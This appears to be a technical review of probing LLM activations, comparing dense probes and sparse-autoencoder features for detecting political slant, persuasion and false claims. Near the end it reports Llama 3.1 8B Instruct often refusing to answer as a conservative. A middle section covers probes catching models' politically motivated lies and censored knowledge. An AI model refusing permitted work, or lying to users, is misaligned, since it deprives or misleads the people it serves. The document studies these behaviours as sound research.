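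The pooling method may matter more on text unlike the training data than on familiar text. A classifier that uses only the last token's activation depends on how texts end. Many congressional tweets end in a link, and a post by a member of the public may end in a joke or a hashtag, so the last activation could differ even if the political content is the same. An average or maximum over all tokens depends less on the ending.

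In the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues got comparable results from pooling by the maximum over the prompt and from using only the token that closes the user's turn. They suspect that the chat model gathers information about the whole request at that token. A bare tweet has no such token, but a team could add one by presenting each post to the model as a user's message. Smith and colleagues also expect that a dense probe with learned pooling would do well on their task, but they did not try one. Kantamneni and colleagues built such a probe but tested it only on data like the training data. Their eight tests on shifted data used the last token.

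### From lawmakers to news outlets

Kim and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence on how detectors perform on political text unlike their training data. They trained on 552 prompts containing little more than a politician's name, one for each person who served in Congress between 2019 and 2021 and one for the president.

The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual positions.

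| What the probes predicted | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers absent from training, best single probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Lawmakers absent from training, average of 32 probes | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| 400 American news outlets, average of 32 probes | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

For the first two rows, they split the lawmakers into halves, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. This avoids the leakage that may affect Tam's results, since no lawmaker appears in both the training and test data. But the language model's own training data probably included a great deal about the lawmakers in the test half, and the prompt gave their names.

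Knowledge of party accounts for much of the correlation. In recent Congresses, nearly every Democrat has had a more liberal score than every Republican. Suppose the parties are the same size and a probe places all Democrats to the left of all Republicans. Its rank correlation is then

0.75 + 0.25 × (rank correlation within each party)

A probe that detected party but ordered the members of each party at random would score 0.75. Llama-2's score of 0.870 implies a correlation of about 0.48 within each party, so the probes captured some of the difference between moderates and hardliners, but much less than the 0.870 alone would suggest.

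The correlations for news outlets are 0.07 to 0.17 lower than those for lawmakers. Vicuna had the best result on lawmakers and the worst on outlets. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but here, as with the SAE reconstructions, results on familiar material predicted results on new material poorly.

Two checks by Kim and colleagues make it unlikely that these results are accidents of fitting. When they shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the best probes reached only about 0.15, which is presumably above zero because it is the best of about a thousand attempts. When they replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, the results were slightly better in two models and slightly worse in the third. Since a more flexible classifier extracts little extra information about ideology from these activations, an SAE's nonlinear encoder probably has little to add either.

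### Parties in other countries

The same Llama-2 probes did much worse on parties outside the United States. Kim and colleagues tested them on 411 such parties, using scores from the Manifesto Project, which places parties on a left-right scale according to their election programmes. Each prompt asked for a statement by a lawmaker from a named party. The overall correlation between the probes' predictions and the scores was 0.531, but the correlation varied greatly by country.

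| Country | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | 0.920 |
| Australia | 0.916 |
| Canada | 0.883 |
| United Kingdom | 0.845 |
| Some other countries | Weak or negative |

These four countries are English-speaking, so a mostly English training set presumably contains a lot of text about them. The Australian result also suggests that the Liberal Party's name did not cause the probes to place it on the left. Where the correlation is negative, the probes put parties in roughly the wrong order, and a team relying on them would confuse left with right.

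Figures for single countries are unstable because most countries have only a few parties in such data. With five parties, swapping two that are two places apart in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation from 1 to 0.6. Errors may also arise because the model learned little about a small party, because it represents left and right in American terms, or because the Manifesto Project's scale measures something different from DW-NOMINATE. Kim and colleagues suggest that a single line may fit less polarised countries poorly. If so, a classifier with separate features for several kinds of party might do better than one that uses a single direction, but their experiment did not test that.

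### New issues and a moving zero point

Kim and colleagues studied new issues through steering rather than detection. They gave Llama-2 facts about two events that happened after its training data ended, a law on nuclear energy and the 2023 strike by American car workers. They shifted its activations along the probes' directions as it wrote, and had GPT-4o rate the slant of 21 essays on each event. The strength of the shift correlated with the rating at 0.48 for the law and 0.47 for the strike. The highest correlation they report for the same model on nine familiar issues, such as abortion and gun control, was 0.61.

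In the published example about the strike, pushing left produced praise for the workers' solidarity, and pushing right produced one sentence calling the strike unnecessary. In the example about the law, the model supported it in both cases but gave different reasons, citing benefits for poorer communities in one and energy security in the other. The directions thus affect more than a memorised list of positions. However, these examples show only that the directions can influence what the model writes about a new issue, not that a probe can detect slant in what other people write about one.

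A fixed cutoff could also fail on new text. If every score moved to the right by the same amount, the AUC and the rank correlation would not change, but a cutoff chosen on the old text would flag the wrong posts.

Probes trained on politicians' names may well have a different zero point on essays. Kim and colleagues had the three models write 90 essays each on the nine issues without asking for any political slant, and scored every token with the probes. The average was on the conservative side of zero in all three models, at 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna. Yet GPT-4o rated statements that the same models wrote on the same issues without steering as liberal on average. The prompts differed, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but a team that applies such probes to a new kind of text should choose its cutoff again on a labeled sample of that text.

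### Steering as a test of transfer

Teams often ask a chat model directly whether a text is liberal or conservative. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) examined how such answers relate to the direction found by a dense probe. Zhang trained the probes with Kim and colleagues' method, then steered three models while they judged 240 political statements. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the voices of 40 members of Congress, on six subjects including abortion, immigration and aid to Ukraine.

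Zhang steered the models at seven strengths, from far left to far right, and averaged their judgments at each strength. The table shows the correlation between strength and judgment for each model, by number of attention heads steered. A negative value means a model called more statements conservative when steered to the left.

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
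| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Each correlation rests on seven points, so only those above about 0.75 in size are unlikely to be due to chance. Ten of the fifteen are that large. The seven in Llama-2 and Qwen are all negative, and the three in Llama-3.1 are all positive. The correlations don't measure the size of the effect, since a small but steady drift would also give a correlation close to 1 in size. The effect was large in Llama-2, at least. The model called most of the statements conservative when 32 heads were steered as far left as possible, and most of them liberal when the same heads were steered right.

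Zhang compares the negative pattern to a change in point of view: after a model moves left, the same statement is further to its right. Llama-3.1, the model Tam used, showed the opposite pattern. Zhang attributes this to the model not distinguishing between holding a position and perceiving one. A simpler possibility is that steering left made the word "liberal" a more likely answer, regardless of the statement. In either case, a direction that predicts ideology in every model can have opposite effects on a related task in different models.

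In a harder test, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or as a conservative and asked whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. When answering as liberals, all three chose Biden almost regardless of steering. When answering as conservatives, Llama-3.1 shifted as expected, but Llama-2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered to the right. Zhang suggests that vote choice may depend on other directions, or that safety training may have made the answers harder to change. The instruction to answer as a liberal may also have left too little for steering to change.

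A third task was to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language. Steering Llama-2 moved its rewrites towards the chosen side, according to GPT-5's ratings. Steering it to the right also made some of the text incoherent.

These results don't measure how well a probe detects slant, because Zhang changed the model's activations instead of using them to score the statements. They are still a reason not to assume that one direction works for every political task. A probe's direction can predict a lawmaker's ideology accurately but have little effect on how the model answers a question about voting.

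### Portraits and pictures from Twitter

Zhang (2026) trained a dense probe on politicians' names and then applied it to images. The work, a master's thesis titled *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, extends the earlier study and uses Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts both text and images. The model converts an image into tokens that pass through the same layers as words, so the probe can score each token.

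The average score correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.54 on 550 official portraits of members of Congress. On 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, including rallies and memes, a member's average score correlated with their position at 0.58. Since the two parties hardly overlap on DW-NOMINATE, detecting party alone could produce correlations this large.

Leakage is also a concern with the portraits because, as Zhang acknowledges, the model may recognise the faces. The largest difference between the parties' portraits was near eye level. The Twitter images are better evidence because many show crowds or graphics, but they can also contain a politician's face or name. A team that scores posts with pictures would have to check that its classifier responds to a meme's content rather than to whose face is in it.

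### Comparing both classifiers on political shift

Tam's comparison includes sparse features but uses only one collection, while the tests of probes trained on lawmakers cover several kinds of shift without including sparse features. A team with congressional tweets and an SAE could compare sparse features and dense probes under several kinds of shift. It could hold out some authors and years, as suggested earlier for Tam's data, and ask readers to label a few hundred posts by the public.

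For each of these tests, the team could compare a dense probe on the activations, a second dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction and a sparse-feature classifier, all with the same pooling method. If the second probe matches the first but the sparse-feature classifier does worse, the classifier probably needs more features or better weights for the ones it has. If the second probe also does worse than the first, the SAE has lost information that matters on the new text, and adding features from the same dictionary is unlikely to recover it.

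## Persuasion, fake news and disputed claims

Even a careful comparison of the two classifiers on party labels would show little about how well they detect posts that mislead or manipulate, because supporters of both parties write such posts. A team that wants to flag attempts to persuade, false claims, or claims on which informed people disagree needs separate labels for each, and it is unclear what the labels for disputed claims should be.

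### Persuasion in conversation

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained dense probes on activations from a late layer of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, as it processed conversations in which one speaker tries to persuade another. One probe predicts whether the listener is persuaded, and another predicts whether the persuader appeals to logic, emotion or credibility. Five more estimate personality traits, with mixed results. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each class.

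The probes were tested on two other datasets. DailyPersuasion contains conversations between AI agents. In PersuasionForGood, one person asks another to give to charity, and the label is whether the listener decides to give.

On DailyPersuasion, the outcome probe reached an AUC of 1.0 by the second-to-last turn. It classified whole conversations with 95% accuracy, but the published precision and recall imply that well over 90% of those conversations ended in successful persuasion, so labelling every conversation "persuaded" would be about as accurate. The probe's 91% accuracy on single replies by the listener is more informative, because those replies were split about evenly between the two classes.

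On the human conversations, the AUC peaked at turns 8, 10 and 12, when listeners usually say whether they will donate. It was lower at the start and the end, when people mostly exchange pleasantries. In one failed attempt, the predicted chance of success rose when the speakers parted with "Have a nice day!", apparently because the probe did not distinguish friendliness from agreement.

The human collection has few refusals, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write more. Some of a probe's score could therefore come from recognising machine-written text. This is probably not the main reason for the score, because a probe should be able to recognise such text from the first few turns, where the AUC was low.

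They also asked Llama directly whether the listener was persuaded. Its answers were most accurate at about the same turns as the probe's predictions, and about as accurate there. The probe was faster, provided the model had already processed the text.

For the three kinds of appeal, the probe did better than prompting the same model, but the reference for comparison was weak. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on the labels with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both used the three labels equally often, they would have agreed about 55% of the time. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1-Nano's answers as the reference. At each turn, they averaged the predicted shares of the three appeals over all conversations and measured how far each method's average was from the reference. Two methods can have the same average and still disagree about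 every conversation, so this result is little evidence of accuracy on a single text.

A larger problem for a team that wants to flag persuasive posts is that every conversation in this study contains an attempt to persuade. The outcome probe learned to tell successful attempts from failed ones, and the appeal probe learned to tell one kind of attempt from another, but neither had examples of text that makes no attempt. A post also has no listener whose reply would show whether the persuasion worked.

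The study did not test SAE features, so it does not show which kind of classifier detects persuasion better. Tam's dictionary contains a feature for angry, high-conflict rhetoric that fires equally for both parties, which suggests that an SAE can learn aspects of style that party labels miss. But this feature would be an imperfect detector of persuasion, because some angry writing isn't meant to persuade and some persuasive writing, such as a flu-shot reminder, isn't angry.

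Unreliable labels would also make the comparison harder. Suppose two readers mark each post as an emotional appeal or not, half the posts are such appeals, and each reader errs at random on 21% of them. Their kappa would then be about 0.33. An AUC measured against one reader's labels would shrink towards 0.5:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − 2 × 0.21)

A real gap of 2.4 points between two classifiers, the size Tam found at layer 18, would be measured as 1.4 points. To detect it, the team would need more posts or several readers for each post.

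### A perfect score on fake news

Kantamneni and colleagues tried both methods on the same data for separating fake news articles from genuine ones, one of their 113 tasks. They list nine classifiers for this task, six of them using SAE features. All nine have an AUC that rounds to 1.000, so each ranks at most one in 2,000 pairs of fake and genuine articles in the wrong order.

A single SAE feature reaches an AUC of 0.968. Its automatic label is "references to conspiracy theories and secretive organizations", and many false stories do involve conspiracies. But if the feature were simply on or off, its firing rate would have to be about 94 percentage points higher on fake articles than on genuine ones to reach that AUC. Fake and genuine articles are unlikely to differ that much in how often they mention conspiracies. The label may be too narrow, or the fake articles may share something else,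 such as the house style of a few websites.

Source markers could have a similar effect. If the genuine articles came from one news agency and kept its name in the opening line, a classifier could identify them from that name rather than from their claims. Kantamneni and colleagues do not examine this possibility. They shortened long texts to 1,024 tokens by removing the beginning, so the name would have survived only in shorter articles. They did find a similar shortcut in three tasks that sort news by topic, where one feature scored about 0.99, apparently by responding to text length.

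A task on which every method scores perfectly cannot show which method is better. For example, two classifiers might score 0.90 and 0.60 on articles with no source markers. If every article had a marker that both classifiers recognised, both would score 1.000 and the 30-point difference would disappear. The tie would not show that they are equally good at detecting false claims.

### Plausible falsehoods

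TruthfulQA, another of the 113 tasks, should be harder because its questions invite common misconceptions, which makes the false answers sound plausible. But Kantamneni and colleagues leave it out of their table of results for individual tasks, so the table does not show which method did better on it.

The table includes two tasks on true and false answers about everyday knowledge. The SAE columns use 128 features from the SAE with 408 active features per token.

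| Task | Dense, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Dense, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| General common sense | 0.695 | 0.708 | 0.697 | 0.697 |

The dense probe leads clearly on physical common sense. The sparse-feature classifier leads by 0.013 on general common sense, but that is only about one standard error if the test set was of average size for the study (about 1,945 examples). Neither task involves politics, and two tasks are too few to establish which method is better at detecting false claims.

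Max-pooling raised the SAE's average score on tweets but lowered its score on physical common sense by more than six points. This may be because truth depends on how the parts of a statement fit together. In "Paris is in Germany", for example, "Paris" and "Germany" are both harmless words, and only their combination is wrong. The last token's activation can reflect that combination, while a maximum over tokens can come from a word unrelated to the error. A team may therefore need one kind of pooling for loaded language and another for falsehoods.

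### What a truth probe learns from settled statements

A truth probe is usually a dense probe trained on short statements whose truth nobody disputes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives "The city of Paris is in France" as an example, along with sums such as 13 + 71 = 84. It trains logistic regression on the final token's activation, using 70% of each dataset.

In data like these, a true statement is usually also widely accepted, common in print and assigned a high probability by the model. A probe can score well by detecting any of these properties. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes failed even on simple negated statements. Marks and Tegmark took such failures as a sign that the probes might have learned a property that only correlates with truth in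 the training data. The failure on negation matters for political claims because the opposite of "The tax cuts paid for themselves" is a negated statement.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood. It compares false statements that people in a past era believed with false statements they did not believe. The direction that separates the two groups is nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's. So a model can represent whether people believed a claim separately from whether it is true, and a probe trained on one distinction may not detect the other.

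Disputed claims are hard to label as true or false. Informed people may disagree about them because the evidence is incomplete, because a phrase such as "paid for themselves" has several meanings, or because they weigh values differently. A probe trained on settled facts, such as the location of Paris, will still output a probability that a disputed claim is true, but there is no agreed answer to check it against.

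### Lies about politics

Some tests of truth probes on political content avoid this problem by measuring whether the probes detect when a model is lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on one kind of falsehood and tested them on others, including politically motivated falsehoods that models produced themselves. All four dense probes had AUCs of at least 0.98 on the politically motivated falsehoods in every model except the smallest.

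That is a strong result, but it concerns a different task. A model that gives a false answer for political reasons may still represent the correct one internally, and the probe could be detecting the conflict between the two. When a model reads a stranger's post, the claim comes from the stranger rather than the model. If the model represents no settled answer to a disputed question, there may also be nothing for the claim to conflict with.

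*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) also trains dense truthfulness probes on Chinese models that censor some of their answers. One of its measures is recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of positives a probe catches when its cutoff allows one false alarm per hundred harmless texts. A team that flags posts could use the same measure. If 100 of 10,000 posts contained false claims, this cutoff would produce 99 false alarms among the other 9,900.

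### Disputed claims under a political persona

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, applied both kinds of classifier to the same disputed political claims. They trained the classifiers on settled statements and asked whether the results changed when Llama 3.1 8B took on a political role.

GPT-5-mini wrote 4,596 pairs of statements for training and testing, based on Wikipedia articles on uncontroversial subjects. One statement in each pair is true, and the other changes a detail to make it false, for example by calling *2001: A Space Odyssey* a romantic comedy. The 1,840 test statements come from articles that were not used for training.

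They compared three classifiers:

- a dense probe on all 4,096 dimensions
- a sparse-feature classifier with eight features from a public SAE
- a classifier built from the model's representations of chosen words, such as "true", "accurate", "false" and "mistaken"

The third guards against clues that a learned probe might pick up from the wording of the training statements. The researchers trained all three without a system prompt, the opening instruction that sets a model's role. They then added one sentence telling the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

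Without a persona, all three classified 94% to 99% of the settled statements correctly. They stayed accurate under both personas, except that the sparse-feature classifier fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. Its errors on the 1,840 statements rose from about 55 to about 220, far more than chance would produce.

The drop suggests that the eight features are more sensitive to the persona than the dense probe is, but there are other possible explanations. The persona may have shifted all the scores relative to the cutoff without changing their order, which would lower accuracy but not AUC. The SAE was available at only one layer, while the researchers chose the dense probe's layer by its accuracy on validation statements. Eight features may also be too few, since adding more helped on almost every task in the 113-task comparison.

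The disputed set has 360 claims on 12 topics, including election integrity, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic. Half are claims that GPT-5-mini predicted liberals would endorse, and half are opposing claims that it predicted conservatives would endorse. The table gives the median probability of "true" for the liberal claims.

| Classifier | No system prompt | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
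|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 86% | 98% | Well below 50% |
| Eight SAE features | 68% | 75% | Well below 50% |

Only the instruction differed between columns. The word-based classifier also fell well below 50% under the conservative persona, so the reversal does not come from a fault specific to SAEs or learned probes. For conservative claims, all three classifiers gave higher probabilities under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, though they still classified many of those claims as untrue. Kozlowski and colleagues note that the model rarely denied climate change, even when told to answer as a conservative.

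Both methods were tried on the same disputed claims, but without labels for truth, the results can't yet show which does better. The liberal persona multiplied the dense probe's odds of "true" by about eight and the sparse-feature classifier's by only 1.4. This doesn't establish that the sparse features are steadier, because a classifier that gives less extreme probabilities will show smaller movements anyway, and the sparse-feature classifier was the one that lost accuracy on settled statements. The dense probe's 86% doesn't make it better than the classifier that gave 68% either, because the labels are a language model's guess about which side is likely to endorse a claim.

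The set also mixes two of the targets. "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" is a false claim that many people believe, and a fact-checker could label it. Other political disputes are about values. Kozlowski and colleagues test some of these separately with 300 first-person actions on topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labor unions. They trained the same three kinds of classifier to separate acceptable from unacceptable actions, again on uncontroversial examples. For actions that conservatives would be expected to approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

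The personas affected how the model represented individual words as well as how it judged single claims. The researchers placed 9,493 common words on two scales, liberal to conservative and good to bad. Without a persona, positions on the two scales were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" also tended to be nearer "good", with a correlation of 0.75. Under the conservative persona, the pattern reversed and was about as strong. A persona therefore changes where the model places a claim relative to a probe's fixed direction.

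The researchers also tested the dense and word-based classifiers on seven other models, of up to 70 billion parameters, and the scores mostly moved in the same direction. In Gemma 3 4B, the dense truth probe's scores moved in the opposite direction on conservative claims. The researchers could not repeat the test with SAE features because their SAE works only with Llama 3.1 8B.

A team that scores posts can avoid the simplest form of this problem by using the same instructions in training and in use, but the scores still would not be neutral. Without any persona, the classifiers classified most of the liberal claims as true, which matches the model's tendency to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. This may partly reflect accuracy, since some of the conservative claims are false, but accuracy cannot be separated from bias using these labels. A long partisan post might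 also shift the model's perspective much as an instruction does, but the experiment did not test this because it changed only the system prompt.

A probability of truth is the wrong output for flagging disputed claims. A score near 50% could mean that people disagree about a claim, that the model lacks information about it or that the sentence is garbled. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither", to true and false. Disputed claims would still need their own label, because "neither" could also cover obscure claims that nobody argues about. Readers from both parties could sort claims into settled and disputed. A team could then train a dense probe and a sparse-feature classifier on the same claims and test both on topics left out of training.

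## What inspecting the features shows

A dense probe gives each post one score, and when a score looks wrong, its thousands of unnamed weights are little help in finding out why. A sparse autoencoder splits the same activation into features, and a person can look up the texts that activate each one. Tam used these features to investigate an odd result of her own, in which neutral answers were associated with Republican scores.

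### A Republican score for balanced answers

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the Instruct model she had used for the tweets and the base model. The base model has not had alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and observe norms such as political neutrality. The sentences covered disputed issues, history, science and everyday matters ("The best way to cook a steak is..."). She scored the layer-18 activation for each sentence with the probe she had trained on congressional tweets.

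The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and its completions often took a side. For example, it continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the voice of that conservative think tank. The Instruct model's scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, and its completions described the foundation from an outsider's perspective or listed arguments for and against a policy. Its average score was still on the Republican side, at 0.169.

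The average prompt scored almost one standard deviation above the average Republican tweet. Republican tweets averaged 0.080, with a standard deviation of 0.097. A cutoff halfway between the parties' tweets would have labeled nearly all 84 prompts Republican. A team with only the dense probe would see that something was wrong but would have to guess the cause.

### Splitting the score into parts

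Tam split the average score with the identity that divides a probe's score into a constant, the features' contributions and an error term.

| Part of the score | Average over 84 prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder bias, the constant b_d | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.013 | 8% |
| Total | 0.169 | 100% |

The largest part, 0.114, is the same for every text. Tam trained the SAE on congressional tweets, so she explains this part as their average position and concludes that it is not evidence about the Instruct model's politics. The conclusion is reasonable, but the explanation does not fit her other figures. The average of all tweets must lie between the two parties' averages, −0.086 and 0.080, so it cannot be 0.114. The constant in an SAE need not equal the average activation, because the features also contribute to that average.

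The constant adds 0.114 to the scores of both the prompts and the tweets, so it also can't explain why the prompts score higher. If half the tweets came from each party, the average tweet would score about −0.003, or 0.172 less than the average prompt. The features and the error would have to account for that whole difference, so the 68% share understates the features' importance.

On a typical prompt, about 34 features pushed the score towards the Republicans by a total of 0.232, and about 30 pushed it the other way by 0.191. The biggest single contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts was feature 32143. Its average strength was 1.2 and its alignment with the probe's direction was 0.027, so it added

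1.2 × 0.027 ≈ 0.032

Tam reports this 0.032 as 79.4% of the features' net contribution. The percentage is high because the other contributions nearly cancel out. The 0.032 is 14% of everything that pushed the score towards the Republicans and 19% of the whole score.

The tweets that activate feature 32143 most strongly contain numbered items, lettered sub-points and cited statistics, on subjects ranging from Chinese military spending to fentanyl. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 that Tam counted. She infers that the feature responds to a formal, itemised style, which alignment training encourages and which Republicans happened to use more often in this collection.

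A single score cannot give this kind of explanation. A team could test the explanation by rewriting some neutral posts as numbered lists and checking whether their scores rise by about 0.03. If they do, a health office that posts its clinic rules as a list will score as slightly more Republican than one that writes them as a paragraph.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than the style. In the steering experiment below, Tam's figures imply an alignment of 0.073 for feature 32143 instead of 0.027, so she may have scaled the probe's direction differently in different analyses. If the tweet scores and the prompt scores are also on different scales, they can't be compared directly.

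### Five silent policy features

Tam also checked the five features she had identified as recognisably political, such as those for attacks on the Biden administration and for crime and inflation. In the Instruct model, none of the five was active on any of the 84 prompts. Of the 20 features with the largest weights in her sparse-feature classifier, only one was active on any prompt. Across all the prompts, 244 different features were active in the Instruct model, compared with 706 in the base model.

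According to Tam, alignment training left the partisan direction in place but disconnected it from what the model writes. This would explain how a model can have enough information to identify a tweet's party and still give neutral answers.

But the SAE learned its dictionary from tweets, and the prompts are not much like tweets. For example, "Abortion access in America should be..." contains no attack or demand. The SAE keeps the 64 strongest features on every input, however poorly they fit, and sets the rest to zero. A feature ranked 65th would therefore be at exactly zero, so the zeros don't establish Tam's point that the policy features were off and not merely weaker. Their strengths before the cutoff would show whether they were faint or absent.

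Rarity also matters, because the average feature in this dictionary fires on only one tweet in 512. Five features tested on 84 prompts have 420 chances to fire, so features of average frequency would fire less than once in total. Political prompts ought to activate political features more often than that, but even in the base model Tam describes only seven cases. In one, the attack feature fired on the Heritage Foundation prompt. In the other six, feature 12677 fired, including on three prompts about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car.

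The two models received the same sentences, so a poor fit between tweets and prompts does not by itself explain why they differ, but the prompt format might. Instruct models normally receive text wrapped in markers for the user's turn, and Tam does not say whether she used them. If she used them only for the Instruct model, its last token would have been the same marker for every prompt. That alone could make its activations more alike, narrow the range of scores and reduce the number of features in use. Giving both models the sentences in the same format would show whether format explains the difference.

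The error term covers only the part of the error that lies along the probe's direction, and errors of opposite sign cancel when averaged over 84 prompts, so a small value doesn't show that the dictionary fits the prompts well. An SAE trained on a broad mix of text would be a better test of Tam's explanation. If its policy features also stopped activating in the Instruct model, the choice of tweets could not be the reason.

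### Steering single features

A feature's name comes from reading the texts that activate it, so checking the name in another way is useful. Tam added the decoder directions of two policy features and three style features, one at a time, to the layer-18 activations while both models completed 12 prompts.

Steering the base model along feature 9036, the one for attacks on the Biden administration, made it call federal diversity programs "a joke". Without steering, it had called them a good idea. The steered model still gave ordinary cooking advice in response to the steak prompt. These results suggest that the feature encodes right-wing attack rhetoric that extends beyond attacks on one president.

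The published examples for feature 19268, the Democratic one, are less informative. With steering, the base model called abortion access a right and criticised a ban on federal funding, but it also called access a right without steering. The Instruct model stayed neutral in every example. Tam takes this as further evidence that alignment training disconnected the features from the output. However, her earlier experiment changed the Instruct model's answers by steering along the probe's full direction, so single features may have been too weak to have the same effect.

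### Finding flaws in the training data

Inspecting features is also useful before anyone trusts a classifier. Smith and colleagues used features to find the question marks in their harmless prompts and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. A team could do the same with political posts by listing the features that differ most between the parties and reading the texts that activate them.

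Kantamneni and colleagues' best feature for Obama-era headlines is a similar reason for caution. It had an AUC of 0.782, and its label was about strings of numbers. If the feature were simply on or off, its firing rates on the two sets of headlines would have to differ by 56 percentage points. Nothing about the Obama presidency would put that many more numbers into headlines, so either the two sets differed in formatting or the label was wrong. Either is a reason to examine the data before using the classifier.

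Kantamneni and colleagues inspected a feature that separated human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, and found that it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They then counted the last characters of the texts and found that ChatGPT's more often ended in a full stop, while human ones more often ended in a space. A classifier that uses only the last token could therefore do well on this task because of how the file was prepared.

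A dense probe can expose the same flaw without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation.

This approach should work well for flaws that dominate a dataset. It is weaker for a classifier that relies on many small clues, because the texts with the highest scores tend to combine the strongest ones. In Tam's data, the top thirty tweets for the dense probe might all attack both the IRS and the border policy, while "Happy Festivus" might rank thousands of places lower. The top thirty tweets for a feature that detects the greeting would all mention Festivus. Kantamneni and colleagues make the related point, in favour of SAEs, that a dense probe reveals one coarse pattern while features can reveal several separate ones.

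Inspecting features reveals a problem only if someone looks at the right feature. One that activates every December on a single senator's tweets will not be among the ten with the largest weights, and few teams will read hundreds. Sorting a dense probe's misclassified posts by author or date may reveal such a problem sooner.

Smith and colleagues point out that because the flaws are in the data, a team can look for them with any model that has a public SAE, then train a dense probe on a different model to score the posts.

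### When the labels are wrong

Most teams will read automatic feature labels instead of the texts that activate the features, and some labels are badly wrong. In a task about Italy, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with an AUC of 0.989, so it must respond to Italian content, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who relied on labels would have deleted the classifier's best feature as a spurious correlation.

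Labels go wrong partly because they come from few texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a language model ten random phrases that activate a feature and ten that do not, and ask what the first ten have in common. If a tenth of a feature's activations concern a second theme, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten examples will include it.

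Using only the strongest activations causes a different error. Tam named feature 12677 from its top thirty tweets, which were about social justice, abortion and guns. The feature also fires, more weakly, on a sentence about breakfast, which a reader would not expect from those tweets. On a social network with far more posts about food than about abortion, most of the feature's activations could be weak ones like this.

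Researchers check a feature's label by having a language model use it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Smith and colleagues warn that averaging these scores over a whole dictionary can hide a serious problem. If 950 features each fire on one text in 1,000 and have labels that score 0.9, while another 50 each fire on one text in five and have labels that score 0.1, the average score is 0.86. But the average text activates about 11 features, and about 10 of them have labels that score 0.1.

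| How the average treats features | Average label score |
|---|---|
| Every feature counts equally | 0.86 |
| Features count in proportion to how often they fire | 0.17 |

A typical text activates about eleven of these features, and ten of them have poor labels. The second average therefore better reflects what a person will see when reading the features of one post. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

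The best remedy is probably to relabel the features using the team's own texts. Jiang and colleagues used feature labels to search documents for properties such as a hedging tone. When they relabeled the features, the search improved most on documents similar to those used for labeling. Relabeling 16 features with posts from the network in question takes an afternoon. A classifier that uses all 32,768 features would make this a large project and produce more labels than anyone would read.

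### Counting political features

In *When Models Refuse*, Kabir (2025) counts features as well as reading them, to explain why Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often refuses to answer as a conservative while Gemma 2 9B, a model of similar size, usually complies. Kabir suggests that Llama lacks the political features it would need. Across 126 political statements, 18,458 different features were active in a public SAE for Gemma and 4,412 in one for Llama. The average number of active features per statement was 7.3 times as high for Gemma.

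Kabir calls these political features, but the count includes every feature that fired on any token of a statement except the opening marker. Many will have responded to grammar or punctuation. A narrower count in the paper includes only features that fired more often with one side's answers than with the other's. By this count, Gemma has 368 and Llama has 157, a ratio of 2.3.

Even this ratio may reflect the SAEs more than the models. Kabir argues that the comparison is fair because both dictionaries have about 131,000 features and were trained on similar text. But the number of features active per token is a separate design choice. In the 113-task comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma SAEs with between 68 and 408 active features per token and Llama SAEs with 55. A difference that large could produce a sevenfold gap even if both models encoded the same amount of political information.

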